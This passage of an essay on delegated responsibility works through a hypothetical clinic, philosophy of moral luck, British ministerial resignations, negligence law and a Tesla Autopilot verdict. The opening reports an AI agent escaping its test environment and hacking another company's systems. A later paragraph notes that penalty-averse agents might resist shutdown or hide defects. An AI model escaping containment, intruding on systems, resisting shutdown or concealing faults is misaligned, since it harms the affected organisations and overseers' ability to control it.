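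Shapira and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. But the important human choices can remain easy to identify even after a very long series of machine actions. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, and that no human directed each step. But OpenAI had instructed it to pursue advanced hacking, had weakened its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed.

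### Responsibility as a role that machines can fill

Burgess would extend responsibility to machines mainly for convenience. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) offers a theoretical case for doing so, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that responsibility is a social role societies assign to encourage good behaviour. On this view, a machine could fill the role without free will or consciousness. When people delegate a task to an AI system, it "inherits responsibility for outcomes", with the aim of improving its future behaviour rather than blaming it.

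In their example of preparing a machine for the role, designers build ethical constraints into its training, and the system also checks its decisions before acting, using a formal logic of obligation and permission. A trading program, for instance, would maximise profit subject to limits on where the money came from and where it went. A booking agent could have a rule against buying non-refundable tickets when the date is ambiguous.

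This is coherent, but the role is modest. People also rely on a smoke alarm to do a job, and repair it when it fails. Calling the booking agent responsible in this sense identifies what its makers need to correct, but does not reduce their own responsibility. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues accept this, saying that delegation does not absolve people and that ultimate responsibility stays with those who create, deploy and regulate the systems. Their proposal gives machines something like task responsibility and leaves humans as responsible for outcomes as before.

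DeBardeleben doubts that a machine can fill even this role as a person does. Accountability affects people before they act, because they know they could lose a job or a licence for misusing their authority. Engineers can retrain an agent or shut it down after a failure, but the agent had no career to lose when it acted. A functionalist can reply that the role was meant to change future behaviour, and retraining does that. Developers could build agents that want to avoid penalties, but DeBardeleben points out that such agents might resist shutdown or conceal their defects. It seems safer to penalise the organisations that decide what an agent may do.

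### Certification, insurance and their limits

Organisations can also agree in advance which of them will be responsible for an agent's work. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) define "responsibility transferability" as the degree to which responsibility for an output can shift between organisations through contracts, professional arrangements or working practice. They argue that certification, warranties and insurance increase it, so a company can buy an agent's work more like any other component. They illustrate this theory with examples but do not test it against what companies do.

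Ana's flight is an easy case for it. Checking a date takes seconds, the loss is mostly money, and an insurer can estimate how often such mistakes happen. But "responsibility" refers to several different things here. An insurer that refunds the $900 takes over a loss, while a certifier that tested the booking agent becomes responsible for the quality of its own testing. Neither takes over the duty to fix the date format, which still belongs to the companies that built the agents.

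Verification and insurance do not remove a duty that attaches to a person rather than to a task. Hydari and Muzaffar note that a lawyer remains responsible for a brief she files even if every citation has been perfectly verified, and a doctor remains responsible for a clinical decision even if an outside system recommended it. If Ana's clinic used an AI agent to recommend doses, insurance could cover the cost of an overdose, but the doctor who acted on the recommendation would still be responsible. Regulators and professional bodies could change some of these rules, but Hydari and Muzaffar expect such duties to stay with the person wherever a profession does not let its members delegate their judgement.

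They also describe how an organisation can hand over work and lose control of its rules. Suppose the clinic's staff tell various agents, in everyday language, which patients' messages to pass to a doctor. The clinic's policy is then spread across instructions that nobody owns, tests or updates, but the clinic still has to answer for every message an agent failed to pass on.

One remedy is to name a "responsibility anchor", which *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines as a person or office with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains. An agent can do the work and be recorded as having done it, but it cannot be the anchor. The anchor must also be able to reject the risk in practice. If Ana had to sign for the dosing agent's recommendations but could not switch it off, she would be a moral crumple zone.

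## Whether a careful delegator has anything left to answer for

Suppose Ana chooses and supervises Ben faultlessly, and one night he still gives 50 mg instead of 5. The retention and transfer views differ most in cases like hers. If she had been careless, both sides could hold her responsible for her carelessness, but she has done nothing wrong.

### Five versions of the overdose

The overdose could have come about in several ways:

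- Careless choice: Ana hired Ben without ringing his last employer, who had dismissed him for dosing errors.
- Missed checks: she chose Ben well, but never looked at his charts or asked whether anyone else did. The clinic's rules made checking them the job of Dev, the day nurse, who didn't do it.
- Slip: she chose well and checked regularly, and Ben misread one label.
- Poisoning: Ben gave the overdose on purpose, and nothing in his past or his conduct could have warned her.
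- Machine failure: she had replaced Ben with a thoroughly tested dosing machine, which failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

The table gives each view's verdict on Ana. The gap view here is that nobody is responsible for a harm unless somebody had enough control and knowledge. The last column lists the people who would most naturally have to pay under each view if no contract or law settled the matter. It is the least certain column, because an insurer or a court can make almost anyone pay.

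| Version | View | Did Ana fail in a duty? | Must she explain? | Is she to blame? | Who should pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless choice | All three | Yes, to choose with care | Yes | Yes | Ana and Ben |
| Missed checks | Retention, gap | Yes, to oversee | Yes | Yes | Ana, Ben and Dev |
| Missed checks | Transfer | No, if oversight was wholly Dev's | No, Ben and Dev must | No | Ben and Dev |
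| Slip | Retention | Not in any duty of care | Yes, as well as Ben | No | Ben, perhaps Ana |
| Slip | Transfer, gap | No | No, Ben must | No | Ben |
| Poisoning | Retention | No | Yes, her choice and her checks | No | Ben |
| Poisoning | Transfer, gap | No | No, Ben must | No | Ben |
| Machine failure | Retention | Not in any duty of care | Yes, her decision to use it | No | Ana |
| Machine failure | Transfer | No, if the maker took on the duty | No, the maker must | No | The maker |
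| Machine failure | Gap | No | Nobody can explain the failure as their own act | No | Nobody, unless an insurer or the public does |

Everyone can agree that if Ana chose Ben carelessly, she is responsible for that choice. She made it before he had taken on any duty, so transferring the duty to him could not have made him responsible for it.

The views disagree about the missed checks because the transfer view lets Ana rely on Dev. Her obvious excuse is that she didn't know he had stopped checking, but Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. If an oil company rewards its drilling team for finishing fast, its executives should expect the team to neglect safety. Ana should likewise expect checks to lapse if nobody asks about them. The transfer view is therefore right about the missed checks only if she had also lost the duty to ask about them,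 for instance because the clinic's owners had told Dev to report directly to them.

In the slip case, Ana took all the care she should have. She might still have failed in a stricter duty to ensure that the patient got 5 mg, and the law does impose some duties of that kind. If she had no such duty, the dispute is about what she has to explain. On the transfer view, she need only tell the family that the dosing was Ben's job, while on the retention view she must also tell them why she gave it to him and how she checked on him.

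The verdict that Ana retains responsibility for the poisoning needs separate support, because she could not have foreseen it. But when the family first ask what happened, they don't know which of the five versions is true, so they can't tell whether she was careful or careless until she explains what she did. This is a good reason to think that even a faultless delegator is answerable. A visitor who saw Ben pick up the tablets may also have to describe what he saw, but nobody would ask the visitor to justify having put Ben on the ward.

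The transfer view has trouble explaining the machine failure, because a machine can't take over a duty and its maker may not have agreed to take it over. On the retention view, Ana still has to explain why she used the machine. She would deserve blame only if her choice was bad, although Porter sets a low threshold for what counts as a bad choice.

All three views can agree that Ana deserves no blame in the cases of the slip, the poisoning and the machine failure, but they disagree about whether she still owes the patient anything.

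### What the driver feels

Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, raises the same question without any delegation. In "Moral Luck" (reproduced on the website The Information Philosopher), Williams separates two kinds of regret. Anyone who hears of the accident can regret it, thinking how much better it would have been if it had not happened. The driver feels agent-regret, which a person can have only about his own actions or actions he regards himself as taking part in. It includes the thought that he might have acted differently. A passenger in the cab would not feel it unless she thought she could have prevented the accident.

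Other people will try to comfort the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, and Williams thinks they are right to. But they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

Agent-regret also affects what people want to do, and Williams offers a test for it. Suppose an insurer compensates the victim and somebody else has already paid the premiums. If this settles the agent's unease, he was concerned only that the cost be distributed fairly. If he still wants to do something for the victim, his regret is deeper. A cheque from the insurer would probably settle the matter for Ana if Ben lost a patient's coat, but it would be disturbing if a cheque settled it after an overdose that left the patient unable to walk.

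Williams thinks a person can feel agent-regret about almost anything she caused by doing something intentionally. Ana put Ben on nights intentionally, so Williams's account covers delegators like her. We would still expect Ben to feel worse than Ana after the slip, because he gave the dose. If he had instead poisoned the patient deliberately, she might reasonably feel that he had used her.

### Wolf's nameless virtue

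In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) describes two slightly negligent drivers who have put off having their brakes inspected, which makes an accident 10 per cent more likely. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other gets home safely. Wolf argues that they deserve equal blame because they were equally careless.

Yet Wolf thinks the drivers should not react in the same way. Suppose the driver who killed the child reasoned that thousands of people neglect their brakes and that he was no worse than any of them. Wolf would find this appalling, even though it might be true. She is troubled that he treats the death as having little to do with him, as if his real self included only what he willed.

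He lacks a virtue that Wolf can't find a name for. People who have it expect to answer for their actions, and they interpret "their actions" broadly when someone has been harmed. They offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. Wolf suggests that they might also offer to pay for a vase their child broke, or take the blame for harm caused by the practices of an agency they run. The virtue requires judgement, because people can take too much responsibility as well as too little.

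Wolf calls this a virtue partly because it resembles generosity. But a bystander who offered to replace the vase would be generous too, and people might find his offer puzzling, whereas they expect one from the person who broke it. So she adds that it is healthy to accept that one's life includes effects one did not choose. She applies this to people who were not at fault as well as to those who were.

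Of these examples, the head of the agency is the closest to Ana, but Wolf introduces it with a "perhaps". Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, reads Wolf as discussing only things people have done inadvertently, which would exclude most of what employees do. Mason also worries that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort views of what "people like us" should be. If so, a young nurse might apologise for every accident on the ward and a senior surgeon for none, and both might think they were taking the right amount of responsibility.

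Wolf's account also falls short of what the retention view needs. A generous person gives more than justice requires, so nobody can demand the extra from her. If Ana told the family only that the dosing was Ben's job, she would lack the virtue Wolf describes, but she wouldn't necessarily have denied them anything they were entitled to.

### Enoch's power to take responsibility

The philosopher David Enoch argues that people can have a duty to take responsibility. The abstract of his chapter, *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), sorts events by how closely they connect to a person's agency. She is responsible for her own actions whether she admits it or not. She can't make herself responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it is too far from anything she does. Enoch calls the area in between penumbral agency. His examples are the actions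 of her country and her young children, and the consequences of her own acts that she couldn't control.

Enoch thinks a person isn't responsible for these things to begin with, but can make herself responsible by an act of will, and sometimes has a moral duty to do so. He accepts Williams's view that agent-regret is often appropriate, but explains it by this duty and not by any responsibility the driver already has. This explanation requires only that luck can affect people's duties, not that it affects how much blame they deserve. It is not unusual for luck to affect duties. Someone who happens to walk past a drowning child has a duty she would not have had on another street.

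Enoch's examples don't include employees, but Ben's slip seems to fit, since he was doing Ana's work under her supervision. An overdose at a hospital across town would be too remote from her. This limit also counts against letting any general who is senior enough accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous weapons do, because she would need some connection to the weapons beyond her rank.

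But a defender of the transfer view could accept Enoch's account, because it implies that a careful delegator retains no responsibility. If Enoch is right, Ana was not responsible for the overdose until she took responsibility for it. If she had refused, she would have been at fault for refusing but still not responsible for the overdose.

It is also hard to see how an act of will could change Ana's relation to something that has already happened. Enoch argues that the idea is coherent, and it is easiest to accept if Ana takes on a set of duties, as people do by an act of will whenever they make a promise. She could undertake to explain the overdose and help the patient without changing the facts about who caused it.

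### A feeling, a courtesy or a duty?

Opponents of the retention view can object that it seems to have shrunk from the claim that Ana keeps her responsibility when she delegates to the claim that she should feel bad and say something kind. Even the feeling may be unwarranted. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) imagines a driver, Larry, who was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. If Larry did nothing wrong, any self-reproach seems to rest on a mistake. The kind words can even do harm. Thompson complains that some officials "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences.

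The best reply is to say what Ana has to do. *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes three things that people call taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Ana can't honestly accept fault for the slip, because she wasn't at fault. But she may have obligations regardless of how she feels, and the patient can complain if she doesn't fulfil them. She should tell the patient promptly what dose he received and see that he gets treatment. She should also hand over the records, explain why Ben was working alone, and change whatever made the two tablets easy to confuse.

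One of Porter's examples shows why such duties fall on particular people. An army sends an autonomous missile to destroy a munitions factory in the mountains. It hits the factory and kills nobody, but debris contaminates the only clean drinking water of a village below. Nobody was negligent. It would be good of any country with spare water trucks to send them, but the villagers have a special claim on the army, because it chose to fire the missile for its own purposes and they suffered the harm.

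An explanation can also be too vague to fulfil the duty. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said it aimed to give the fullest possible account, not to assign individual blame. Thompson finds this puzzling, since wanting to give a full account seems a reason to look at what individuals did. For the same reason, it would not be enough for Ana to say that the clinic's procedures had failed. She would have to say who wrote the roster, who checked the charts and how often.

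A more serious objection is that Ana has these duties because she runs the clinic, not because she delegated the dosing. Suppose she retires the day after the overdose and Carla takes over. Carla now has to produce the records, arrange the treatment and change the packaging, although she had nothing to do with Ben's appointment. Most of what the patient needs therefore comes from whoever holds the office. But Carla can't say why Ana chose Ben or what Ana saw in his charts. If the family ask, Ana should tell them, even though she has retired.

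So the objection is largely right about repair but wrong about explanation. Ana keeps the duty to explain her own decisions, as the retention view requires. This duty is small compared with what people usually mean when they say responsibility can't be delegated, but it is more than a courtesy, because nobody else can fulfil it.

### Crichel Down

British ministers are a useful test case because they delegate nearly everything, yet they have to explain their departments' conduct to Parliament and often face calls to resign when something goes wrong.

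In July 1954 the agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over the handling of 725 acres of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. By his account in Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, the Air Ministry bought the land before the war for a bombing range and passed it to his ministry in 1950. Two years later Commander Marten, whose wife had succeeded one of the original owners, asked for the return of her part. Dugdale decided instead to keep the land as one farm. Officials had promised to consider other people who wanted to rent it, but nobody told those handling the matter about the promise until they felt bound to another tenant. A public inquiry found serious errors but no corruption.

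Dugdale told the House of Commons that he had to accept "full responsibility to Parliament for any mistakes and inefficiency of officials", just as he took the credit for their successes. He added that he did not have to endorse their actions or protect them from the proper consequences. The inquiry had criticised five officials, and the government moved one of them to other duties. Dugdale's acceptance of responsibility therefore did not relieve the officials of theirs.

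Later in the debate the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, explained what a minister owes in different cases. A minister must protect an official who carried out his explicit order or properly followed his policy. If an official makes a mistake that involves no important policy or individual right, the minister accepts responsibility, although he was not personally involved, and promises to correct it. If an official does something reprehensible that the minister did not know about or approve of, the minister need not defend it but must still tell Parliament what went wrong.

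These last two rules closely match the retention verdicts on the slip and the poisoning. Ministers have to explain and correct what happened, but Maxwell Fyfe did not suggest that they deserve blame or must resign.

Dugdale's resignation doesn't show that a blameless minister has to leave office, either. The Spectator's *At Westminster* reported that the inquiry excused him from any responsibility for the muddles. But he also had to defend a decision of his own, for which he separately accepted full responsibility. He had lost support in his own party too, and an opposition speaker said its backbenchers had "hunted and harassed him". He may have resigned because of his officials' mistakes, his own policy, his party's anger or some mixture of them.

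### Accountable but not responsible

About forty years later, Sir Richard Scott led an inquiry into exports of defence equipment to Iraq. Sir Robin Butler, Britain's most senior civil servant, told the inquiry in writing that ministers "must always be accountable for the actions of their departments", as Hansard's *Ministerial responsibility* records. According to the summary in Hansard (1997), he held that they are not necessarily responsible, in the sense of being liable to take the blame, for everything that happens there. David Willetts, a minister, drew the same distinction between accountability and responsibility in Hansard (1996).

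This seems right, and a defender of the retention view should say the same about Ana after the slip. It also fits what John Major said as prime minister, that whether a minister should resign would depend partly on the minister's personal responsibility for the failure (John Major Archive).

The size of modern departments makes a distinction like this necessary. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* reports a concern that it has become unrealistic, even absurd, to expect a minister to be responsible for everything a department does. Maxwell Fyfe offered a partial answer in 1954. A minister can't follow every case, but he can instruct officials to bring him anything important, difficult or politically dangerous. If they fail to, he can at least explain what he told them to do.

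Many MPs disliked Butler's distinction. Timmins, in *Inquiry 'has failed to provide the machinery for openness'*, reports that Scott endorsed it although a cross-party committee had vigorously rejected it. Another committee, whose conclusions appear in the 1997 debate, also rejected it. Its members thought it impossible to distinguish clearly between matters for which a minister is liable to take blame and those for which he is merely accountable.

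That is a reason for caution, but not for abandoning the distinction. Nobody can say exactly how rarely Ana could check the charts before becoming negligent, but checking every morning is plainly different from never checking. An unclear boundary is more worrying when the person who might be to blame decides where it lies.

### Policy and operations

The 1995 dismissal of Derek Lewis, head of the Prison Service, raised this worry. Six prisoners had escaped from Whitemoor prison in September 1994, and three from Parkhurst the following January. A report by General Sir John Learmont severely criticised both Parkhurst and the management of the service. On 16 October, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, told the Commons that Learmont had not found that any of Howard's policy decisions had caused the Parkhurst escape, and that Lewis no longer held his post (Hansard, 1995).

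Three days later Howard asked the Commons to endorse a general rule that the Home Secretary was accountable for everything in the Prison Service and responsible for policy, while its director general was responsible for day-to-day operations (Hansard, 1995).

Howard's wording resembles Butler's, but he divided responsibility by subject, which doesn't reliably show who deserves blame. A minister who ignores repeated warnings about broken locks can be to blame for an operational failure, and one who adopts a sensible policy may not be to blame if it fails through bad luck. Jack Straw, speaking for the opposition, argued that the only way to judge a policy is by how it works in practice. He also quoted the chief inspector of prisons, Judge Stephen Tumim, who thought Howard's distinction meant the Home Secretary was "not responsible for anything at all".

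Straw's other argument was that Howard had never really left operations to Lewis. In 83 working days, the service had sent ministers 1,000 documents, including 137 full submissions. Howard replied that he could not be properly accountable unless he knew what was happening in the prisons. He had a point, because Ana doesn't take over the dosing by reading a chart. But if she told Ben which tablets to give, she could not later say the dosing had been entirely his.

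The evidence about Parkhurst's governor, John Marriott, falls somewhere between these. Lewis decided to move him to other duties. According to minutes that Straw read out, Howard asked whether Marriott should be suspended instead and said a move would look like "a fudge". Lewis claimed Howard put him under extreme pressure. Howard denied telling Lewis to suspend Marriott or threatening to instruct him to. The minutes show that Howard questioned an operational decision, but not that he made it.

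Lewis sued over his dismissal and won full compensation and costs, according to *Political Responsibility for UK Prison Security* (1998). Statewatch's *UK* puts the payment at £220,000. The payment settled what the government owed Lewis, but not who was to blame for the escapes.

Polidano (1997), in *The Bureaucrat Who Fell Under a Bus*, defends the use of agencies like the Prison Service and denies that they cause ministers to make scapegoats of officials. Agencies can work even if nobody can separate policy cleanly from operations, but ministers must then be open about their own part in decisions. Straw asked several times whether Howard had insisted, against Lewis's advice, on announcing that Marriott would go that day. Howard answered that every decision had been Lewis's. He said he had not insisted on Marriott's removal that day only when another MP later asked him about it. Since Howard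 accepted that he was accountable for everything in the service, he owed the Commons a direct answer the first time. Without one, MPs could not tell whether he had left operations to Lewis, as he said, or was blaming Lewis for decisions that Howard had helped to make.

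## How the law assigns responsibility for delegated work

Members of Parliament could leave unsettled who was to blame for the Parkhurst escape, but a court has to decide every claim that comes to trial. Judges have therefore worked out in some detail what people owe when someone they delegated work to does it badly. Their rules show which obligations an institution can move from one person to another simply by deciding to. What the rules show about blame is less clear, because most of them are about money.

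### The painter and the caretaker

In English law and many other legal systems, someone who hires a competent independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. The hirer is liable only for their own negligence, such as hiring a firm they knew to be careless. Suppose Ana's clinic hires a competent firm to paint its windows, and the painter carelessly knocks his ladder onto a visitor's car. The visitor can claim from the painting firm but generally not from the clinic.

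As Lord Sumption explains in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the law of negligence usually makes people liable only for what they themselves do carelessly. The clinic chose the firm with care and did none of the painting itself, so it had no duty to paint carefully that could pass to someone else.

Under vicarious liability, the clinic would have to pay for the car if its own caretaker had knocked the ladder over while painting, however well Ana had trained him. Sumption calls this the only true exception in the common law to the principle that people are liable only for breaching their own duties. The employer "commits no tort himself" (a tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence) but has to pay for the employee's as a matter of public policy. Courts have extended the rule to relationships that resemble employment, such as a Catholic order's relationship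 with its brothers, but never to truly independent contractors.

Vicarious liability makes another party liable without releasing the person who did the damage. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), which Lady Hale cites in *Woodland*, the House of Lords let an employer recover from its careless lorry driver what it had paid to the man he injured. The liability falls on the employer, who may not be the person who delegated the task. If Ana works for a salary, the clinic pays for the caretaker's mistake, even though she gave him the job. She took as much care over the painter as over the caretaker, so the difference in liability between the two cases can hardly reflect what she deserves.

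### A swimming lesson in Essex

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl at an Essex school went to a public pool with her class for a swimming lesson. The county council, which was responsible for the school, had hired a business owned by Beryl Stopford to provide the lessons, and Stopford had supplied a swimming teacher and a lifeguard. The girl got into difficulties, and someone found her "hanging vertically in the water". She survived with a serious brain injury and sued the council, alleging that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent.

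Neither the teacher nor the lifeguard worked for the council, so it was not vicariously liable for them. A judge dismissed the argument that the council was still liable for any negligence on their part, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the argument. No court had yet heard evidence about what happened at the pool, so the ruling meant only that the council would be liable if the teacher or the lifeguard had been negligent.

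The court held that the council had a non-delegable duty. The name is misleading, because anyone with such a duty may delegate the work and usually does. An ordinary duty of care requires a person to be careful in what she does herself, whereas a non-delegable duty requires her to ensure that whoever does the work does it carefully. Hiring a competent contractor is therefore not enough to fulfil it.

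Sumption wanted to stop this exception "from eating up the rule" about contractors. He put aside an older group of cases about dangerous work and highway hazards, and found that the others shared five features.

| Feature | At the swimming lesson |
|---|---|
| The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant | The victim was ten years old |
| An existing relationship puts the victim in the defendant's care and gives it a positive duty to protect her | She was a pupil, in school hours |
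| The victim has no control over how the defendant performs that duty | Neither she nor her parents chose who would teach her |
| The defendant has delegated part of the duty, together with its care or control of the victim | The council's contractor took charge of the children in the water |
| The contractor was careless in that very task, not in something incidental | The alleged carelessness was in teaching and supervising swimmers |

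Sumption held schools to this standard mostly to protect people who can't protect themselves. The law requires parents to send their children to school, and parents can't check the contractors a school uses. He also thought the burden on schools would be modest. Until recently they had employed most of the people who did this work and had been vicariously liable for them, and fee-paying schools already owe the same duty by contract.

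Lady Hale added an argument from consistency. She imagined three girls, Amelia, Belinda and Clara, each injured by careless supervision during a school swimming lesson. Amelia's parents pay fees, so she can sue her school under its contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming staff, so it is vicariously liable. Clara's state-funded school uses a contractor, so without a non-delegable duty she could not sue the school at all. Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would find this difference perplexing.

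The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that liability should rest only with whoever was at fault, and that contractors are often richer than the people who hire them. Hale replied that large organisations now outsource their work to much poorer businesses with little or no insurance. This is a good reason for making the council pay, but it doesn't suggest that the council did anything wrong. Hale says that a defendant can breach such a duty without being at fault.

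### Providing and arranging

*Woodland* supports the retention view. The general rule spares people who hire contractors from liability, partly because they don't usually control the place where the contractor causes an injury. But Sumption says that someone with a non-delegable duty is liable even without that control. In an Australian case he discusses, the national government had set up a school and left the state of New South Wales to run it. The High Court of Australia held the national government liable for a pupil's injury even though it could not give the teachers instructions.

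Private agreements can't remove the duty either. Sumption quotes the nineteenth-century judge Lord Blackburn, who said that a person with such a duty may have the contractor promise to reimburse him, but remains liable to anyone who is hurt. Even if Stopford had agreed with the council to bear the whole cost of an accident, the girl could still have claimed from the council because, unlike a creditor who accepts a novation, she had not released it.

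But the duty comes from what the council had undertaken, and other people can delegate the same work without having that duty. Parents who hand their child over to the same swimming teacher would not normally be liable for the teacher's negligence. The council would also not be liable for a zoo keeper's carelessness on a school trip, because it had not given him control of the children. In an earlier case, a court rejected a claim against an education authority over a negligent taxi firm that drove children to school, because the authority's duty was only to arrange and pay for transport, which it had done.

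A defender of the transfer view can accept *Woodland* and say that a person's responsibility depends on which duty she took on at the start. Someone who undertakes to provide care is still responsible if a contractor provides it badly, but someone who undertakes only to find a carer has fulfilled her duty once she has found a good one.

Ana's clinic almost certainly undertakes to provide care. If Ben came from an agency and carelessly misread the label, the clinic would breach its duty to the patient even if Ana was not at fault. But if a supplier had put 50 mg tablets in a 5 mg box and nobody at the clinic could have known, the clinic would not have breached this duty, because nobody it relied on to treat the patient would have been careless. Blackburn thought that a man rebuilding his house had to see that his builder used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee that his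 neighbour's wall would survive.

### Commanders who fail to prevent or punish

Criminal courts are more reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another did. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for her troops' crimes. But the prosecution must prove that she had effective control over the troops and knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to. It must also prove that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation, and that the crimes resulted from her failure to control the troops properly.

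Suppose a colonel learns on Monday that one of her platoons has killed prisoners. She does nothing, and on Tuesday it kills more. She can be guilty in connection with Tuesday's murders, but the soldiers are still guilty of them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies "in addition to other grounds of criminal responsibility", so her guilt gives them no defence. An order from her would rarely have given them one either. A court could convict all of them without shortening any soldier's sentence on account of her conviction.

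The colonel had a duty to report Monday's murders, but her silence afterwards can't have caused them. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander in her position is responsible for the murders or only for her failure to act. The second answer seems more accurate, unless her earlier neglect of discipline made the murders more likely.

The standard also depends on whether the superior is military or civilian. A colonel could be convicted for carelessness, but a civilian such as a minister is responsible only if she knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

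Jean-Pierre Bemba's case shows how much the commander's own conduct matters. He was a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him under Article 28 in 2016, but in 2018 its appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, though his soldiers' acts were still crimes. The appeal judges found that the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures, partly by paying too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country.

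Under US Navy rules, a captain has "absolute" responsibility for her ship, but Article 28 of the Rome Statute doesn't make a commander guilty merely because she was in command. By the Article 28 standard, Ana could be liable for what happened at the clinic if she never looked at the charts, but not if she chose and supervised Ben well.

### Dividing the damages

Courts can divide damages among the people at fault. Suppose a careless builder and a careless architect cause a wall to collapse, and their neighbour loses $100,000. A court puts the builder's fault at 70 per cent and the architect's at 30. Under several liability, the builder owes only $70,000 and the architect only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full $100,000 from either of them, and whoever pays more than their share can then recover the excess from the other through a claim for contribution.

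| | Both can pay | The builder is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | The builder pays $70,000 and the architect $30,000 | The architect pays $30,000, and the neighbour bears a loss of $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The neighbour collects $100,000, and after contribution the builder has paid $70,000 and the architect $30,000 | The architect pays $100,000 and has a worthless claim for $70,000 against the builder |

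The choice of rule matters only when someone at fault can't pay or can't be sued, because then either the innocent neighbour or the partly guilty architect must bear the builder's share. Both rules can be defended. Making the architect pay protects the neighbour, who did nothing wrong, but the architect did not cause the builder's bankruptcy, and $100,000 is a lot to pay for 30 per cent of the fault.

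Florida has changed how it divides liability among wrongdoers. According to the Florida Supreme Court's *YH Investments, Inc. v. Godales*, the state first allowed contribution between them in 1975. Before that, an architect who had paid the whole $100,000 could not have recovered anything from the builder. Today, *Fla. Stat. 768.81* requires courts in most negligence cases to order each party to pay only according to its percentage of fault. The same careless drawing could therefore have cost the architect $100,000 or $30,000, depending on the year, even though the architect's responsibility for the wall was the same.

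The Florida Supreme Court's *Fabre v. Marin* shows how several liability can reduce what a victim collects. A jury found Mrs Fabre and Mr Marin each 50 per cent at fault and awarded Mrs Marin $350,000 for losses such as pain and suffering. Mr Marin, her husband, was not a defendant. The court held that the Fabres owed only half of that sum, so she could not collect the other $175,000 from them.

Florida's statute also normally reduces a victim's damages by her own percentage of fault, but if she was more than 50 per cent at fault, she usually recovers nothing. Someone with losses of $100,000 can therefore recover $50,000 if she was 50 per cent at fault, but usually nothing if she was 51 per cent at fault. A legislature may have good reasons for drawing a line there, but it would be odd as a measure of responsibility, because one percentage point of fault can't make that much difference to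 what anyone deserves.

The percentages add up to 100 only because the court is dividing a bill, so they lend no support to the pie fallacy.

### A driver and a carmaker

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

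Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set total compensation at $129 million (Reuters, 2025), making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. McGee's share would have been about $86 million, but he was not a defendant. He had already settled a separate case with the victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

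Tesla had argued that McGee alone was responsible. After the verdict, it complained that the victims' lawyers had blamed the car although McGee had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day (Michigan Public, 2025). But Judge Beth Bloom had ruled before the trial that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025).

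Tesla has a better argument about control. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and argued that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019. On this account, he had not delegated the decision whether to stop, because he was pressing the accelerator himself. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that carmakers will leave out useful safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane, for example, might make a car brake for things that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision.

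The victims faulted Tesla for choices it made long before McGee dropped his phone. They said the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, watched the driver with a camera to check that he was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The first two features could have helped only by keeping McGee from relying on Autopilot as he did. If a company can foresee that drivers will trust a system too much, their mistakes don't excuse it for ignoring the danger. Whether Tesla ignored it, and whether those features would have saved Benavides Leon, are questions of fact on which people can reasonably disagree.

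Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is three times Tesla's own share, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

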